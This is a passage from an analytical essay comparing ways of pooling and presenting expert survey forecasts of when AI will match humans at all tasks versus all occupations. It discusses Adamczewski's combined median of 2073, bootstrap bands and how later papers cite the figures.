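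One remedy is to *winsorize* the probabilities, which means replacing any value beyond a chosen limit with that limit, but the limit then largely determines the answer. If 70 of 100 respondents think an event is almost impossible by some year and the other 30 think it almost certain, their average probability is about 30%.

| Limits on each probability | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
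|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 29% |
| 1% and 99% | 14% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 6% |

Adamczewski found a similar match in the survey data, where probability averaging gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. He considers those limits too severe because the fixed-probability questions asked for 10% and 90% years, and it would be odd to ask for those probabilities and then treat anything more extreme as untrustworthy.

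### Tasks or occupations

The wording of the milestone affects the median much more. The gap between HLMI and FAOL has appeared in every published round of the survey.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

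The gap is strange because an occupation seems to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about FAOL, respondents also forecast when four specific jobs would be automated and then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates later. From testing the questions, the researchers also suspect that some people associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. They suspect that some also think about when employers will adopt the machines, although the question asks only about feasibility.

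A third set of questions asked respondents to estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their research area had covered while they worked in it. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because nobody knows how many research areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

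Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He combines all the answers into one panel, resampling the FAOL answers so that each wording has equal weight, and applies median pooling. We can also average the two curves from the first table, joining each curve's known points with straight lines, to separate the effect of combining the questions from the effect of the median.

| Answers and pooling rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
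|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, probability averaging | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, probability averaging | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, probability averaging (interpolated) | about 2037 | about 2080 | probably after 2140 |
| Both, median pooling | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adding the FAOL answers moves the HLMI median about 33 years later. Switching from averaging to the median then moves it back by only about seven years. The same switch has larger effects elsewhere, making the 20% date about 11 years later and the 80% date decades earlier. (The last row also uses Adamczewski's more flexible curves, but these matter little.)

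The result also depends on the weight given to each wording. If every set of answers counted equally, HLMI would have 69% of the weight, and the averaged curve would reach 50% in about 2068 instead of 2080. Switching to the median makes less difference than this. It also makes less difference than question format, since the HLMI medians from the fixed-probability and fixed-year halves are 17 years apart.

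Combining HLMI and FAOL makes sense if respondents were trying to describe the same event and the wording distorted their answers. If they took FAOL to include adoption by employers, 2073 is a compromise between forecasts of two different events. We can't tell from the survey which is true. Researchers could test this in a future round by asking the same people both questions and then having them explain any gap.

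### A band around the mean and the range of opinion

Grace and colleagues draw a 95% *bootstrap* band around each averaged curve. To make one for HLMI, an analyst does the following:

1. Draw 1,714 respondents at random from the 1,714 in the sample, allowing repeats.
2. Average their curves.
3. Repeat many times.
4. At each year, mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The band shows how much the average might have differed with another sample of similar researchers. It gets narrower as the sample grows, even if people disagree as much as before. Suppose half the respondents give an event no chance by some year and the other half are certain of it. With 1,714 respondents, the band would run from about 48% to 52%, although nobody gave a probability near 50%. With the 461 people who answered the HLMI question in 2022, it would run from about 45% to 55%. Grace and colleagues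 warn that the narrower band in 2023 reflects the larger sample and doesn't mean respondents' forecasts had converged.

Adamczewski replaces the bootstrap band with shading that shows the middle half of individual forecasts. For the combined question, this range runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103. A range containing 95% of the forecasts would cover almost the entire chart. He thinks showing the range of opinion is the clearest improvement in his analysis.

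Even this range is wide partly because it combines answers to different questions in different formats, not only because people disagree. A panel whose members all agreed could still produce a wide range if the wording strongly affected their answers.

The bootstrap also can't measure errors that a new sample would repeat, such as bias in who responds. One known bias appears small. According to AI Impacts, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others. They made up about 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region is known. Correcting their share would move the median earlier by less than a year, far less than the 69-year gap between the wordings.

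### Where the numbers stand

The 2023 survey is the latest ESPAI round with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. The journal version of the 2023 paper came out in October 2025, ten months after Adamczewski's reanalysis. It kept the original method and the separate medians of 2047 and 2116.

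These answers are now three years old, and other forecasts have since moved. Grace and colleagues note that the median on Metaculus's question about general AI moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. We can't simply subtract eight years from the ESPAI dates, because the forecasters and definitions differ.

Newer surveys don't provide a direct replacement either. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a new LEAP round that asked about AGI timelines, but AGI is a different milestone from HLMI and FAOL. In the AI Futures Project's survey of forecasts for 2025, the median for HLMI was 2030, but that survey defined HLMI as AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. Its respondents also held unusual views for AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* characterizes them roughly as junior AI professionals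 who expect HLMI by 2040 and worry about its consequences. Charting 2047 and 2030 as successive expert forecasts would therefore compare different people's answers about different events.

### Which date people quote

To see how researchers use the ESPAI results, Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that reported an HLMI or FAOL forecast, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

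Six is a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If the authors who reported one milestone had each chosen it by tossing a coin, the probability of all six picking HLMI would be 1 in 64. But they may have picked HLMI because the abstract gives that result first, or because more than twice as many people answered that question, rather than because they wanted an early date.

Adamczewski sees these citations as support for a combined figure, which would stop readers from choosing the date they like. The argument against one is that it hides the most surprising finding, a gap of about 70 years between the dates forecast for two descriptions of nearly the same achievement. A reader who sees only 2073 can't tell how much that date depends on giving the two wordings equal weight.

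He also advises against reducing the forecast to one year. In his summary, surveyed experts consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This conveys more uncertainty than a median does, but the early date depends heavily on his choices. HLMI alone reaches 20% in 2031, and averaging the combined answers gives about 2037. "Unlikely by 2048" could therefore mislead someone deciding whether to prepare for the 2030s.

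Grilo (2025) reposted the analysis as *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a title that turns the combined result into a claim about earlier reports. The combined median of 2073 is 26 years later than the widely cited HLMI date of 2047 but 43 years earlier than the neglected 2116, so experts' timelines are "longer" only for readers who had heard just the HLMI date.

One commenter objected that at least a quarter of the experts gave automation a 100% chance by 2103, and so didn't seem like experts. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident. Some probably were, but the survey never asked about 2103, and the 100% comes from curves fitted to their answers. If an expert gave a 90% chance within 15 years, an exponential curve through that point reaches 99.9995% after 80 years, which a chart would show as 100% even if the expert never claimed to be certain.

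Publishing the HLMI and FAOL curves alongside the combined curve would address most of Adamczewski's concern while keeping the gap visible. A one-sentence summary could give both medians: researchers surveyed in 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Anyone who quotes that sentence in full will also show that the forecast depends on which question researchers were asked.
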